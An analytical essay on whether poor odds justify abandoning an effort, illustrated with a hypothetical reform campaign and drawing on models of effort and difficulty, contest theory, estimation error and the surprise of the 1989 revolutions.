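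The odds are the obvious way to fill this gap. Anyone committed to the reform wants it to pass, so they have reason to prefer whatever raises its chance most. Suppose a group could use its 20 units either on a march that adds 0.1 points to that chance or on lobbying that adds a full point. Choosing the march because duty doesn't depend on the odds would serve the aim poorly.

### Starting what one will not finish

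The most awkward cases for this view are attempts that do harm unless somebody completes them. The usual example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced in 1978 and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed in an influential 1986 paper. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student about to give a job talk asks the professor to comment on the paper.

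| What the professor does | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Accepts and writes the comments | A first-rate job |
| Declines, so the student asks somebody else | A second-rate job |
| Accepts and never writes the comments | No job |

The professor can write the comments, but if he accepts, he will freely put them off until it is too late. Should he accept?

Philosophers called actualists say he should decline, because what he ought to do depends on what would actually happen, and if he accepted, the student would end up with no job. Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, and his laziness does not excuse him from taking it.

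Both verdicts face objections. If the professor follows the possibilist verdict and accepts, he brings about the worst result, and possibilists have to give the same verdict even if the student's life is at stake. Many possibilists reply that he has an unconditional duty to accept and write, and a conditional duty to decline given that he won't write. Actualists seem to let him escape a duty by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, answer that he ought to decline and also ought to accept and write, though he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes their defence that he ought to decline only because he wouldn't write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that would no longer be true, so he would have left no duty undone.

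The campaign can have the same structure. Suppose that abandoning it halfway would use 10 units of effort and lower the reform's chance from 2% to 1.5%, because legislators would conclude that nobody cared. The abandoned campaign would then lose 35 units, 10 in effort and 25 in the reform's expected value, while a completed campaign would gain 30. The volunteers should therefore start only if they are more than about 54% likely to finish, even if they have a duty to run the whole campaign.

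This probability differs from the 2% because it is partly up to the volunteers. They can collect pledges in advance or hire an organiser, just as the professor can ask a colleague to demand the comments by Friday. If they could easily do this and don't, their unreliability is not a good excuse for staying at home. But if they have tried and still expect to give up, starting anyway would only damage the cause.

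Often the people who have to finish a task are not the ones who start it. Estlund imagines a patient who will die without surgery, and two doctors, Slice and Patch, who will each go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because Patch won't stitch the wound and the patient would die in agony. Patch has no wound to stitch. The patient seems to have been wronged, though it is hard to say which doctor had a duty to act differently. Similarly, a society may have a duty to build certain institutions and comply with them, but if its people won't comply, it may be wrong to build them.

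Under Kant's duty to posterity, one generation may begin work that only later ones can finish. Kant observed that Mendelssohn, who worked hard for the enlightenment of his people, could not have hoped to succeed unless others carried on after him. If each generation's work is useful by itself, like teaching children to read, it is worth doing even if the next generation might stop. But when half-finished work would do harm, Kant's argument doesn't excuse people from asking how likely their successors are to finish it.

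### What the odds cannot change

Sometimes the right aim is to behave well oneself, and then the chance that everyone else will do the same hardly matters. Estlund's example is a rule against nepotism in government hiring. There is practically no chance that every official will follow it, but an official who refuses to hire a cousin has still followed it. Estlund grants that doing one's part is not always a duty when others don't do theirs, but here it does some good whatever they do.

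The reform is different, because it is valuable only if it passes. Kant and Estlund give good reasons not to lower its value of 5,000 units merely because it will probably fail. They defend *V* in the expected-value rule, but the rule also needs *d* and *c*, which neither philosopher supplies. People who accept everything Estlund says about justice should still drop the weak campaign if there is no other reason to pursue it.

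People can drop a campaign and keep its aim. Suppose an election changes the legislature, so that a campaign that would have added 0.1 points would now add a full point. Supporters who still wanted the reform would have a reason to start campaigning again, while those who had persuaded themselves that it was never worth having probably wouldn't notice the opportunity. Supporters can also work on the obstacles while they wait. Lawford-Smith suggests that people can wear down soft constraints, for instance by using education to change attitudes gradually, so that a reform that is hardly feasible now becomes easier to achieve later. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how much it would improve the reform's chances.

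## Does a low chance mean that effort has little effect?

The unstated premise of the fatalistic inference, that nobody can do much about an unlikely outcome, might still hold as a general tendency. That depends on how the chance of success rises with effort. In one simple model, effort has the most effect when the odds are worst, while in another it has almost no effect when the odds are close to zero.

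### A threshold nobody knows

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) discussed problems of unknown difficulty in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at All Souls College, Oxford. In a related essay, he gives the example of building an economical fusion reactor. He supposes that every problem has a fixed difficulty. People achieve nothing until their total effort reaches that amount, and then they solve the problem. Nobody knows the amount, even to the nearest power of ten. He mainly has research questions in mind, but thinks the model might also suit attempts to change a system, such as political lobbying.

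Suppose the reform's difficulty lies somewhere between 10 units and 10 million. That range contains six tenfold bands (10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on), and someone with no idea which band is right can give each a one in six chance. They can treat doublings in the same way, so that a difficulty between 10 and 20 is as likely as one between 20 and 40. Let *x* be the lowest plausible difficulty, *y* the highest and *z* the total effort. The chance that *z* is enough is the fraction of the range that *z* has covered, counted in multiples:

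chance of success = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln(*y*/*x*) is ln(1,000,000), about 13.8. Doubling the effort from 10 units to 20 therefore raises the chance of success by ln 2 divided by 13.8, which is 5 percentage points. Doubling it from 1 million to 2 million also adds 5 points, taking the chance from 83% to 88%.

The first doubling takes 10 units of effort and the later one takes a million. The gain from one extra unit is the slope of the curve, 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)), so it is inversely proportional to the total effort, *z*. One more unit adds 0.72 percentage points when 10 units are already committed, but only 0.0000072 points when a million are.

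| Chance of success at present | Effort already committed | Extra effort needed to add one point |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 2 |
| 50% | 10,000 | about 1,500 |
| 98% | 7.6 million | 1.1 million |

If this model is right, the fatalist's assumption is backwards, because each unit of effort achieves most when total effort is lowest. Under the expected-value rule, it then makes sense to stop while the odds are still quite poor. For a reform worth 5,000 units, an extra unit of effort gains more than it uses until the total reaches about 362, when the chance of success is 26%.

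These figures apply to someone deciding in advance how much effort to make. If people have already put in a million units and failed, they can rule out every difficulty below a million. Only one tenfold band of difficulty is left, so the next million units have a 30% chance of success. The chance per unit is still almost 17,000 times smaller than in the first doubling.

### When the threshold model fails

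Cotton-Barratt points out that people often know more than the model allows for. Part of a task may be routine and known to take 1,000 units of effort, in which case any smaller effort will fail. Or a slow method may be sure to work with 100,000 units, and the only unknown is whether a faster one exists.

It may also be that no amount of campaigning could pass the reform. In the discussion under Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, a copy of the same essay, one reply recommends calculating the value of the effort as if success were possible, then multiplying by the probability that it is. If there is a 50% chance that the reform is impossible, each doubling adds 2.5 points instead of 5. Failures can also lower the probability that success is possible, as they did in the stopping example.

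In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt uses the model to value fusion research. He supposes that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. An extra dollar then returns about $22. If spending had to grow ten-thousandfold for the same 50% chance, an extra dollar would still return about $11, because the logarithm of 10,000 is only twice the logarithm of 100. So a very pessimistic guess about difficulty lowers the value of effort only moderately, provided that early success is still possible. Cotton-Barratt says effort is almost worthless when success is probably impossible, as with a perpetual motion machine, or certainly far off, as with sending people to other stars.

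*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes this reasoning further. It starts with a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double the resources devoted to it. If a problem were ten times harder to make progress on, people would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get the same 10% chance. The author thinks few solvable problems are that hard. But the post excludes problems that nobody knows how to approach, and these may account for many of the outcomes people call hopeless.

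One commenter gives an example where early effort has little effect. When COVID appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made no appreciable difference, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, whereas raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a large difference.

There is some evidence that returns on effort are logarithmic, though it comes mostly from whole fields of research. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources devoted to science grew exponentially. American approvals of new drugs show the same pattern, though it has other possible explanations. A field also offers many problems of different difficulty, whereas the reform's supporters have only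 one. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that early research money goes furthest than the claim that early campaigners achieve most.

### A fixed shift in the odds

The other model is logistic and uses odds. The odds of an outcome are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a reform with a 2% chance has odds of 2 to 98. Each unit of effort adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

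Suppose a reform passes if support on the day is above a certain line. Support depends partly on luck, and a campaign raises it by a fixed amount. If support is expected to fall close to the line, the campaign could easily decide the result. If it is expected to fall far below, the reform would need extraordinary luck with or without the campaign, so the campaign adds little to its chance of passing. If luck follows a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve, the campaign raises the log-odds of passing by the same amount wherever support is expected to fall.

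The main campaign raises the odds from 2:98 to 3:97, which multiplies them by about 1.5. The same multiplication changes the probability by very different amounts at other starting points.

| Chance without the campaign | Chance with it | Points gained | Gain in value minus the cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.05 | −17 |
| 2% | 3% | 1 | 30 |
| 50% | 60.2% | 10.2 | 492 |
| 98% | 98.7% | 0.7 | 14 |
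| 99.9% | 99.93% | 0.03 | −18 |

For a small effort, the gain in probability is about α*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the present chance. The product *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0196 at 2%, so the same small effort raises the probability about thirteen times as much at even odds as at 2%. When *p* is close to zero, 1 − *p* is close to one and the gain is roughly proportional to *p*, so halving a reform's already small chance roughly halves the good that a given small effort can do.

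The fatalistic inference is partly right, since poor odds reduce what effort can achieve, but they do not reduce it to nothing. How low the chance must be before an effort stops being worthwhile depends on the effort's strength and cost. A campaign that costs 20 units and multiplies a reform's odds by 1.5 is worth running whenever the reform's chance is between about 0.8% and 98.8%. Effort also achieves little when success is almost certain, so anyone who drops a cause with a 0.1% chance for that reason should also stop helping one with a 99.9% chance.

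*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risks of AI, uses the model to argue for giving up on some projects. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods, and she fears that criminals will trick them into giving away money. Coral, a security expert, thinks the company's leader has no aptitude for security. Amber asks her not to give up, since raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral answers that nobody can simply add ten points. If the odds against success were 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might multiply the chance of success by five, but the odds against it would still be 200,000 to 1, a change "from 0.0% to 0.0%". If the chance were 15%, it would make sense to look for ways to raise it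 to 30% or 80%.

Coral's arithmetic is right. Advice that quintupled the odds of a project with a 15% chance would raise that chance to 47%, but the same advice would raise the chance of securing the drones by only four in a million. If the advice took 20 units of effort, it would be worthwhile only if secure drones were worth at least 5 million units. Coral could well be right that they are worth less, but rounding to 0.0% doesn't show that. Her argument also depends on the odds being as bad as a million to one, which she infers from Amber's description of a man she has never met.

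### Counting progress in log-odds

In a 2022 post about the risk that AI will destroy humanity, Yudkowsky proposed a way to keep working when success is very unlikely. He suggested counting progress in "dignity points", which measure how much people increase humanity's log-odds of survival.

According to *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds*, a short summary, he was addressing people who lose motivation because nothing they can do would make survival likely. The summary lists three remedies. People can change their psychology, which is hard, convince themselves that some plan will probably work, or change their goal from "humanity survives" to "my actions increase the log-odds that it survives". They can make progress on this last goal however bad the odds are.

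Apart from any effect on morale, log-odds also help people who disagree about a reform's prospects agree on how effective a campaign would be. Suppose one supporter gives the reform a 2% chance and another gives it 50%. They can agree that the campaign would multiply the odds by 1.5, even though the first expects it to raise the chance by about one percentage point and the second expects ten.

Another advantage of log-odds is that successive gains add up. On the logistic model, one campaign raises a reform's chance from 0.1% to 0.15%, which gains 2.6 units at a cost of 20. Twenty such campaigns in a row would raise the chance to 80%, gaining about 4,000 units at a cost of 400. The first campaign looks useless if judged by the percentage points it adds, but the later ones achieve so much only because of the earlier ones. Someone who expects the other campaigns to follow therefore has good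 reason to run the first.

The objection to counting log-odds is that only the probability matters in the end. Supporters gain nothing from having improved the log-odds of a reform that fails, so treating log-odds as the goal can lead to bad choices. Suppose a group could raise one reform's chance of passing from 0.001% to 0.01%, or raise an equally valuable reform's chance from 40% to 60%. The first option multiplies the odds by ten and the second by only 2.25, but the second adds 20 percentage points and the first adds less than a hundredth of a point.

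The same mistake can happen with a single reform. Suppose a cautious strategy gives it a 2% chance, while a bold one is equally likely to leave it with a 10% chance or a 0.01% chance. The bold strategy is better because it gives the reform about a 5% chance overall. But its average log-odds correspond to a 0.33% chance, so somebody who maximized average log-odds would choose the cautious strategy and cut the reform's chance by more than half.

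Both sides can be right if log-odds measure how much a piece of work contributes and probability measures what the whole effort is worth. A campaigner whose reform has a low chance can use log-odds to choose between two ways of helping it, but should use probability to decide whether to help that reform or another. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* raises a more practical objection. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that survival is very unlikely and that people should maximize its log-odds, but describes the talk of dignity as demotivating and depressing. If others react the same way, the proposal fails to motivate people as it was meant to.

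### When nobody knows which side of the curve they are on

A 2% chance can describe two situations. The reform may need its opponents to have a run of bad luck, which has a 2% chance of happening. Or the reform may almost certainly be hopeless, with a small possibility that it is doing much better than it seems. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Fin Moorhouse wrote using a model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, shows that effort achieves less in the second situation.

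Moorhouse's example is a bill before a city council. In one version, the members are undecided and will vote on their own judgement. In the other, they will follow the mayor, who already strongly supports or opposes the bill, but you don't know which. You give the bill even odds in both versions, but lobbying the members seems more useful in the first.

In Attubato's model, the outcome has an "objective" chance *p*, and a unit of effort changes it by α*p*(1 − *p*), as in the logistic model. You don't know *p*, so you average over the values it might have. The average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the average of *p* minus the average of *p*². The average of *p*² is the square of the mean plus the variance, which measures how far the possible values spread out around the mean. So

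expected influence = α × [mean × (1 − mean) − variance].

For a given mean of *p*, influence is greatest when you know exactly what *p* is. It falls to zero when you are certain that the outcome is either impossible or guaranteed, even if you don't know which.

Two groups of supporters might both give the reform a 2% chance. The first group knows the chance is exactly 2%. The second thinks there is a 96% probability that the reform is hopeless and a 4% probability that its chance is 50%.

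| | Mean × (1 − mean) | Variance | Influence, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 2% | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| 96% hopeless, 4% even odds | 0.0196 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |

The second group has about half as much influence as the first. The formula applies to small efforts, and the gap is wider for the full campaign. The campaign adds 10.2 points if the reform has even odds, but the probability of that is only 4%, so the expected gain is 0.41 points, compared with one point for the first group. That expected gain is worth 20.5 units, so a campaign that would have gained 30 units after its cost for the first group barely breaks even for the second.

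The second group can do much better by finding out which situation it is in. Suppose that for 2 units it could talk to enough legislators to learn whether the reform is hopeless. It would then campaign only in the 4% of cases where the reform has even odds, with an average net gain of 492 units in those cases. Across all cases, the average gain would be 19.7 units, or 17.7 after subtracting the 2 units for the inquiry, compared with half a unit for campaigning without finding out first.

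Forethought applies the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, will achieve a "mostly-great" future. Moorhouse thinks this chance is probably close to zero, but he is very unsure. Allowing for that uncertainty lowers the expected influence of work on the problem by about 60%. He is struck by how small such reductions are, even when the outcome looks almost predetermined, but he considers the subject so uncertain that a factor of two in either direction is minor.

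The reduction can be total, however. *Is flourishing predetermined?*, a summary of the article, describes someone who gives flourishing a 10% chance because they are about 90% sure that humanity is doomed and otherwise pretty sure that flourishing is guaranteed. If they were certain that one or the other was true, the formula would give them no influence at all.

### What the hidden-difficulty model leaves out

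Forethought says that a low probability need not mean low influence, because α can be high. For example, if watering the houseplant in the dry pot raises its chance of survival from 2% to 90%, it multiplies the odds by 441, whereas the reform campaign multiplies its odds by 1.5. The two cases have the same level and differ only in α.

Moorhouse adds that α varies enormously between problems, and that the tenth unit of effort may shift the log-odds by a different amount from the first. The formula also assumes that α doesn't depend on the true chance. He recommends the model only where these assumptions are roughly true. So people can use it to compare two problems on which a unit of effort has a similar effect, but not to find out how much influence their effort has.

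The assumption about α explains why the two models disagree so sharply. In the threshold model, people either have put in enough effort or have not, so the result at any given level of effort is already settled. In Attubato's terms, *p* is always zero or one, so by his formula nobody would have any influence. Yet an extra unit of effort at the start adds 0.72 points, because it may be the unit that takes the total past the threshold. An outcome that is settled at the present level of effort may be different at a slightly higher one. In the council example, lobbying the members does little if the mayor opposes the bill, but one conversation with the mayor might change the outcome.

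### Opponents and minimum sizes

Many outcomes are unlikely because someone is working against them. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two ways of modelling such contests, which include wars, elections, lawsuits and lobbying. In the ratio form, a side's chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts, and in the simplest version it equals that side's share of the total effort. In the difference form, the chance is a logistic function of the difference between their efforts.

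If your opponents put in 100 units and the difference form uses one of Hirshleifer's settings, the two forms give the following results.

| Your effort | Chance (ratio form) | Points added by one more unit | Chance (difference form) | Points added by one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99 | 1.8% | 0.07 |
| 25 | 20% | 0.63 | 4.7% | 0.18 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 1.00 |

In the ratio form, the first unit of effort is the most valuable. In the difference form, a unit achieves about fourteen times as much at even odds as it does at the start. Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits conflicts under ideal conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide, and the difference form suits those where information is poor and the stronger side can tire or be distracted. Politics seems closer to the second description. The ratio form also implies that a side that makes no effort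 always loses, but the reform has a 2% chance without the campaign. However, theory doesn't settle the choice, because both forms can follow from a model in which rival lobbies produce evidence and an audience revises its beliefs (Skaperdas et al., 2016).

In the difference form, one side sometimes does best by giving up. In Hirshleifer's example, winning is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side puts in about 66 units and the second puts in none, which leaves the second with a 6.7% chance. Each of the first units the second side put in would return only about a quarter of a unit. Its low chance is the result of giving up, not the reason for it. It gives up because winning is worth less to it. Hirshleifer finds that the weaker side would not simply withdraw if winning were worth 400 to both.

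Economists say that effort has increasing returns when each unit achieves more than the one before. In the ratio form, returns increase at low levels of effort if the side that puts in more has a strong enough advantage. In one version, where the odds depend on the cube of the ratio of efforts, returns increase until the chance of winning reaches one third. In the extreme case, the side that puts in more always wins. If your opponents have put in 100 units, raising your effort from 0 to 99 achieves nothing, but raising it from 99 to 101 wins the contest.

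Some efforts have increasing returns even without an opponent. Suppose the reform will go to a public vote if its supporters collect 100,000 signatures, and each unit of effort brings in 1,000. A group that stops at 50 units achieves no more than one that never started, although the first 50 units are as necessary as the last 50. People here should decide whether to undertake the whole project, not just its next step. Two groups with 50 units each should work on the same petition. A group with 50 units and no allies should spend them on something else.

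This is the strongest case for thinking that effort has little effect when the odds are poor, but it only applies to efforts that are too small. If 10 units would do nothing, it doesn't follow that 100 would do nothing.

### Telling the situations apart

The same 2% can therefore go with very different prospects for a campaign that takes 20 units.

| Why the reform has a 2% chance | Points the campaign adds | Gain minus the cost of 20 |
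|---|---|---|
| Its difficulty is anywhere from 10 to 10 million units, and supporters have committed only 13 | 6.7 | 314 |
| Legislators lean against it, and supporters know how strongly | 1 | 30 |
| It is 96% likely to be hopeless and 4% likely to have even odds | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| It needs 100 units, and nobody else will supply the other 80 | 0 | −20 |

The most useful thing to find out is whether people have tried. If a reform is unlikely because few legislators have heard of it, its supporters may achieve a lot by telling them about it. More leaflets probably won't change much if legislators have already considered the reform many times and voted it down. A lack of past effort isn't always a good sign, though. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post argues that very neglected problems are often neglected because they are hard to work on. The commenter had looked into helping people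 adapt to extreme heat and could not find any organisation to fund.

More effort is also more likely to help if somebody has an idea they haven't tried. Other commenters on the same post discussed a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. One thought the student must have more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours, since there might be a trick. Another thought less than 1% was reasonable if the student had already used every method they knew and couldn't learn new ones. A campaign that plans to repeat what failed last year is like a student who has run out of methods. The mathematician Richard Hamming, whom the post quotes, said that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because "we do not have an attack".

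Supporters can often learn whether a campaign must reach a minimum size to succeed by working out what the cheapest successful campaign would have to pay for. Anyone could have used this method to see that $2 million would not vaccinate the world. If there is a minimum, the next question is who else will contribute.

Another clue is whether other events would change the odds. If a newspaper story or a new committee chair would noticeably change the reform's chances, a campaign might too. If supporters can't think of anything that would, the result is probably settled, and effort is likely to be wasted unless it can change whatever settled it. Past campaigns in similar places provide better evidence, though people tend to campaign for reforms that were already doing well, which can make campaigns look more effective than they are.

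Finally, a reform can have poor odds because only one of its steps is unlikely to succeed. Suppose it has a 95% chance of getting through committee but only a 2.1% chance of then winning the main vote, for an overall chance of about 2%. On the logistic model, an effort that raises the log-odds of winning the main vote adds about twenty times as much to the overall chance as one that raises the log-odds of getting through committee by the same amount. Volunteers who spent a year lobbying the committee and saw no improvement might conclude that nothing could help the reform, when they had been working on the step that was already likely to succeed.

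## How far can a low estimate be trusted?

Every calculation so far depends on the reform's chance really being 2%. In practice, supporters get such a figure from an argument or a guess, and either may be wrong. When the figure is very small, the chance that it is wrong can matter more than the figure itself.

### An argument that may be flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance given that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

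P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the upright bar means "given that". In their example, there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. The chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The formula also applies to outcomes we hope for. Suppose an analyst gives the reform a one-in-a-million chance of passing. You think there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed and that, if it is, the reform has a 10% chance of passing. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand (1% × 10%), because the analyst's figure adds almost nothing.

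| Analyst's figure | Chance after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.08% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |
| Impossible | 0.1% |

The correction hardly changes the 2% figure, so it matters only to people who have been given much worse odds. As the last row shows, an outcome described as "impossible" could still happen if the argument for its impossibility is wrong.

A 1% chance that an argument is flawed is not unusually high. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues recommend asking separately whether the theory, the model and the calculations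 are good enough. If each has a 99% chance of being good enough, the whole argument has about a 97% chance. Political forecasts rarely get as much checking as scientific papers.

One objection is that a flawed argument could have overstated the chance as easily as understated it. Ord and colleagues reply that when a figure is already close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The same reasoning lowers figures close to 100%. Another objection is that every new argument might also be flawed, so some doubt always remains. But the doubt shrinks if the arguments are independent. If two independent analyses each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the reform's chance in the example falls from one in a thousand to about one in 100,000. Ten analysts who all relied on the same poll would reduce the doubt much less.

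### Why the correction doesn't rescue every long shot

Anyone can say "the experts might be wrong" about any project. If people always assume a 1% chance that the experts are wrong, and a 10% chance of success if so, they will never estimate a project's chance of success at less than one in a thousand. With the same two guesses, a lottery ticket that costs 2 units and has a one in 10 million chance of winning 5 million would be worth about 5,000 units.

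The mistake is in the 10%. If you are wrong about the lottery's odds, perhaps because the organisers sold only half as many tickets as you thought, your chance is still only one in 5 million. Using the formula therefore requires a separate reason to think the outcome would be fairly likely if the argument failed. The reform's supporters might have such a reason if the analyst's whole case were that a certain committee chair would block the reform, and most reforms that get past that chair pass.

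Even if it is right to raise a low estimate, the effort may not be worthwhile. On the logistic model, a campaign that multiplies the odds by 1.5 would raise a 10% chance to 14.3%. There is only a 1% probability that the reform has that 10% chance, so the campaign gains about 2 units on average and costs 20. That gain is still more than 800 times what it would be if the analyst were certainly right. (It would be slightly larger if the chance were known to be exactly 0.1%, because uncertainty about the reform's difficulty reduces the campaign's average influence.) Checking the analysis would be more sensible. If the check found a flaw, the campaign would have a net gain of 194 units. Since there is a 1% chance of that, a conclusive check is worth making if it costs less than about 1.9 units.

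Anyone who uses this correction to revive a favourite cause should also apply it to the other causes they have written off, and to the small chance that their campaign will do harm.

### Numbers that excuse people from acting

Some low estimates have no argument behind them. Yudkowsky's essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* retells how the physicist Leo Szilard, who had seen that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi called it a "remote possibility". When their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

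Yudkowsky thinks the mistake was the 10% estimate, though people could also take the exchange as a lesson in multiplying small chances by large stakes. He knows of no physical reason for so low a figure. He admits he may be unkind to a famously good estimator, but he suspects Fermi would have said "one per cent" if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. If so, Fermi's decision not to act produced the estimate, and more arithmetic would not have helped.

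Yudkowsky also warns that a low estimate can look respectable when it lists everything that has to go right but leaves out the alternatives. Suppose the reform needs ten things to happen, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it. Multiplying those chances gives 2.8%. But if four independent routes each have the same odds, the chance that at least one works is nearly 11%.

He suggests asking what people would have seen if the outcome had been possible. Nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, but this was weak evidence against it, because nobody would have expected one by then even if it was possible. The same test can also support a low estimate. A treatment that has failed in 100 patients probably isn't highly effective, because a highly effective one would have worked by then.

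Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who plans their life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certainly doomed in practice. But he also wants people to stop inventing tiny probabilities for outcomes that may not be so unlikely.

### One person in a crowd of 100

Political change often fails this test, because a movement that is about to succeed looks much the same beforehand as one that isn't. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives the example of 100 people in a square who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join before they will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99.

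The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins too, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 takes the place of the person whose threshold is 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second.

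The same model fits strikes and peaceful protests. A forecaster could know 99 of the thresholds exactly and still not know whether to expect one protester or 100. The example also shows that the chance of success can be low even when one person's action would make a large difference. A mass protest in the second crowd has almost no chance as things stand, yet a friend who persuaded one of the two people with threshold 2 to join the first protester would bring out everybody. An outside observer could not tell that this conversation mattered more than any other.

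Real crowds may be less sensitive to such gaps. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity and so make the result more predictable. The second crowd shows how this could happen. If any one of the 99 bystanders joined on impulse, there would be two rioters, so anyone with threshold 2 would join, and soon everyone would. If each bystander had a 1% chance of acting on impulse, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. So the model shows that small differences can decide a result, but not that they usually do.

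### Why 1989 surprised nearly everyone

In early 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker predicted that the Berlin Wall would "be standing in 50 and even 100 years". It opened that November. Western journalists and the intelligence services of both sides hadn't foreseen it either, according to RealClearWorld's *Everyone Missed Signs of Change in East Europe* (2009). West Germans were a little more cautious. When pollsters asked them that year whether Germany would reunite in the foreseeable future, 6% said "absolutely", 17% said "probably", a third said no and 44% were unsure, according to figures published by GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents.

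The economist Timur Kuran had published an explanation of such surprises that April in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), which was about the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland a few weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, predicted that people his age would not live to see the revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978 his lieutenants were still looking for a country to take him in when his French visa ran out.

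Kuran argues that people hide their dislike of a government while the opposition looks weak. In his model, each person deciding which side to support in public weighs the rewards and safety of joining the side that seems larger against the discomfort of pretending. People who hate the government most find pretending hardest, so they speak out first. Each one makes the opposition look a little larger, which leads somebody who hates the government slightly less to speak out too. A government that nearly everybody privately despises can therefore look secure until a minor event starts the process.

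In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied this to Eastern Europe, where people who hid their opinions misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising. Contrary evidence was hard to get. The Czechoslovak government's bulletin on public opinion carried a reminder that researchers must not show it even to friends and acquaintances.

This helps to explain why so many low estimates failed together. Journalists, spies and opposition leaders were all watching the same public behaviour, so they were not the independent sources they may have seemed. A secret ballot or an anonymous survey would have been better evidence than another foreign correspondent's report. The reform's supporters could likewise ask legislators for their views in private. If legislators oppose the reform in public because they think everyone else does, these conversations might show that it has much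 more than a 2% chance.

Kuran also predicts that revolutions will go on surprising people, and so far they have. The article *Explaining the Unexpected* (2014) finds that the uprisings of 1989 and the Arab uprisings of 2011 both surprised political scientists, but adds that nobody should expect them to predict such extraordinary events. A prediction of surprise is hard to refute. It also gives no reason to think that any particular government is about to fall, because the public looks calm both where people hide their hatred and where they have none to hide.

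### Futility declared too soon

People also misjudge what effort can do. The economist Albert Hirschman examined this habit in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of arguments opponents of reform have used since the French Revolution. One, which he called the futility thesis, is the claim that attempts at social transformation will "simply fail to 'make a dent'" (quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*).

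This differs from the fatalistic inference, because someone could believe that a reform will pass easily but change nothing. In the expected-value rule, it is a claim about *d* or *V*, so if true it would be a good reason to give up. Hirschman complained that people make the claim too soon, on the first evidence that a reform isn't working as planned and before anyone has had time to correct it. A few early failures are usually weak evidence. In the stopping example, one failure lowered the chance that the project was possible only from 25% to 21%.

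Instead of this pessimism, Hirschman wanted people to weigh the dangers of both action and inaction, neither of which they can know with certainty, rather than always favour acting. He quoted a French saying that the worst is not always sure to happen. An argument may still be right in a given case even if reactionaries have often used it.

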